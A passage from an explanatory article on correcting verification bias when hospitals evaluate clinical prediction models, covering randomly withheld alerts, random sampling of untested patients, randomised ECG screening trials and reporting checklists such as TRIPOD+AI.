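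To test the bound under real selection, Liu and colleagues took models trained on MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from a Boston hospital, and used All of Us as the target population. For hypertension and type 2 diabetes, the bound was close to the true loss they measured. They could not check the bound for death in hospital because All of Us lacked the necessary data. All of Us participants are volunteers, so they represent the American population imperfectly.

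The bound does not account for unrecorded reasons for ordering a test, which are the main worry. It could help where the order form is the only place doctors note that a patient looks unwell. It needs that information only for tested patients, as long as doctors sometimes test people who look well. The bound can be too low when samples are small or selection is very strong, and Liu and colleagues advise caution in those conditions.

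### Withholding an alert at random

A hospital that controls part of the testing process can set the testing probabilities instead of estimating them. Corbin and colleagues proposed this for their alert, which discourages laboratory tests with predictable results. The alert removes the easiest cases from the evaluation, so the model looks worse than it is.

One solution is to have the computer withhold a small share of the alerts at random. Doctors go ahead with those tests, and each result gets a weight of one divided by the share withheld. Orders that would never have triggered an alert get a weight of 1. Independence and positivity then hold by design, because every alert has the same nonzero chance of being withheld, regardless of the patient.

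The evaluation has to exclude results from tests that doctors ordered despite seeing the alert. A doctor's decision to override an alert probably depends on the patient, sometimes for unrecorded reasons, so including these results would bring back the selection bias, even if the analyst estimated how often doctors override alerts.

Corbin and colleagues simulated the scheme on 10,000 orders each for hematocrit, troponin and sodium tests, with 5% of alerts withheld. The unweighted AUROC was up to 20% too low, depending on how confident the model had to be to trigger an alert. An error that large could lead a hospital to scrap a useful tool. The error was small when alerts were very rare. It was also small when nearly every order triggered an alert, because the withheld cases were then close to a random sample of all orders. The weighted AUROC was correct on average at every confidence threshold.

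The correction makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 orders would trigger an alert. The last column gives the effective sample size for an average such as accuracy.

| Share of alerts withheld | Tests done that the alert would have prevented | Weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 5 | 2,941 |
| 5% | 300 | 20 | 806 |
| 1% | 60 | 100 | 166 |

Withholding fewer alerts saves more blood draws but makes the estimate depend on a few patients. In the simulation, the weighted AUROC varied more when fewer alerts were withheld.

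The scheme covers only tests that a doctor had already decided to order, so it provides no results for patients whom doctors would never have tested. It can still keep an evaluation valid after a hospital introduces such an alert.

### Testing a random sample

The most direct way to learn about untested patients is to test a random sample of them. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes an efficient version for programs that search hospital records for patients with a condition. Reviewers check every patient the program flags, usually a small number, and a simple random sample of the rest.

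If the reviewers confirm *a* cases among flagged patients and find *c* missed cases in a sample of *m* from the *N*₋ cleared patients, then

$$\text{missed cases} = c \times \frac{N_-}{m} \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{a}{a + \text{missed cases}}$$

This is inverse-probability weighting with probabilities that the researchers set themselves. PPV needs no weighting because the reviewers check every flagged patient.

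In the 10,000-patient example, the model flags 1,880 patients, of whom 460 have the disease, and clears 8,120, of whom 140 have it. A random sample of 400 cleared patients would contain about seven cases. Finding seven would give a sensitivity of 76.4%, with a 95% interval from about 61% to 87%. Finding four would give 85.0%, and finding ten would give 69.4%. The interval would be roughly as wide as the one from weighting the tests that doctors ordered, but it would be valid whatever the doctors' reasons for testing. The hospital already has results for 544 of the flagged patients, so it would need 1,336 new tests for the rest and up to 400 for the sample.

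Tang and colleagues simulated 162 scenarios that varied in how common the condition was, how accurate the program was, how strongly missed cases clustered among patients with higher predicted risk, how many cleared patients the reviewers checked, and how many of those formed a pilot sample. Analysing the checked patients without weights overestimated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average and underestimated specificity by 38. With weights, the sensitivity estimate was half a point too high, and the 95% intervals for the measures that depended on the sample contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time.

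The researchers also applied the method to a program that detects returning breast cancer in patients at Duke University. They had reviewed every patient's chart, so they could draw 500 samples and compare each estimate with the known sensitivity. For cancer that returned within three years, the true sensitivity was 63.0%. With 125 cleared patients in each sample, the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 45% to 87%. The method is correct on average, but a small sample contains too few missed cases to be informative.

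Hospitals could use the pilot sample to find where missed cases are concentrated and check more patients there. In the simulations, this narrowed the intervals by about 4% when predicted risk was a good guide to missed cases. It gave no consistent benefit in the Duke data, so a simple random sample is probably good enough for most hospitals.

The design gives biased estimates if the people actually checked are not a random sample. Tang and colleagues repeated all 162 scenarios with the odds of being checked in the second stage 1.2 times as high for patients with the condition as for other patients at similar predicted risk. Estimated sensitivity and negative predictive value became too low, and their intervals missed the true values more often. If the whole sample in the 10,000-patient example had the same fault, it would contain about 20% too many missed cases, and the estimated sensitivity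 would drop from 76.7% to about 73%.

This matters more for blood tests than for the chart reviews in the study. Reviewers can read any chart, but a patient has to agree to a blood test, and people with symptoms may be more willing. A chart review also can't detect diabetes that nobody has tested for. A hospital checking the New York model would have to invite patients for new HbA1c tests, follow up those who did not come, and report how many never had the test. It could then use a sensitivity analysis to show how much the refusals might matter, and far fewer results would be missing than in the original records.

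### Randomised screening trials

A randomised trial can measure whether using a model changes care, but most trials don't measure the model's accuracy in untested patients. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction in Routine Care* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined three trials of ECG models for detecting weak heart pumping. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pushes out with each beat, and the two larger trials counted 50% or less as low. The reference test is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

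The trials included 37,467 people. Those whose doctors received the model's result were 1.36 times as likely to get a new diagnosis as those who had usual care (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.64). The review's evidence table gives the ratio as 1.35 and rates the certainty of the finding as low, although the text describes it as high. The reasons given for the low rating include doctors knowing which patients had been screened and differences in how the trials defined and followed up the condition.

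Who received an echocardiogram differed between the trials:

| Trial | Participants | Who had an echocardiogram |
|---|---|---|
| United States, outpatients and hospital patients | 22,641 | Patients whose doctors ordered one |
| Taiwan, hospital patients | 13,631 | Patients whose doctors ordered one |
| Nigeria, pregnant women and new mothers | 1,195 | Everyone in the screening group |

In the American and Taiwanese trials, screening hardly changed the number of echocardiograms (risk ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.09). Doctors seem to have found more cases by choosing different patients to scan. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in undiagnosed disease, so comparing their diagnoses is fair even though most patients' disease status is unknown.

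The number of missed cases remains unknown, however. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that doctors would have to screen 204 people to find one extra case. Together with the risk ratio, this implies about 136 new diagnoses per 10,000 people with usual care and 185 with screening. Screening would have left 115 people undiagnosed if 300 in every 10,000 had a low ejection fraction, and 815 if 1,000 did, but the trials would have produced the same results either way.

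The predictive values have the same limitation. Among patients whom the model flagged and who then had an echocardiogram, about 20% in the American trial and 34% in the Taiwanese trial had a low ejection fraction. Flagged patients without an echocardiogram may have been healthier. The review also reports negative predictive values above 95% and suggests that a negative result could reasonably rule out the condition. That is too strong for the two larger trials, because cleared patients had an echocardiogram only if a doctor ordered one. A high negative predictive value is also easy to achieve when a condition is rare. If 2% of people have it, a model that clears everyone has a negative predictive value of 98%.

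The Nigerian trial has the opposite strengths. Its comparison of diagnoses is hard to interpret because one group had far more echocardiograms than the other, which alone would uncover more disease. But everyone in the screening group had the reference test, so sensitivity and specificity can be estimated in that group without verification bias. The estimates would apply to pregnant women and new mothers, and would probably rest on few cases, since only 2.0% of women receiving usual care were diagnosed with the condition.

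A larger trial could answer both questions by leaving most decisions to doctors and giving an echocardiogram to a random sample of the patients who would otherwise go without one.

### Reporting guidelines

Jethani and colleagues followed TRIPOD, a 2015 checklist for studies of prediction models. Under its 2024 successor, TRIPOD+AI, authors should describe how participants moved through the study, how much data was missing, how they handled the missing data and why they left any data out. STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, builds on an earlier checklist that covers how authors handled missing results from either the new test or the reference test. Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI to judge whether a study's analysis included everyone it should have and whether the authors handled missing data appropriately.

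A study can meet these requests and still conceal selective testing, because the answers depend on whom the authors count as participants. If the New York researchers had defined their participants as outpatients with both an ECG and an HbA1c result, they could have truthfully reported no missing labels. Their flow diagram instead starts with all eligible outpatients and narrows to the tested group, which shows how few had both tests. Authors who start from the target population can also report the reasons for testing they could not record and the value of Λ at which their main conclusion would change.
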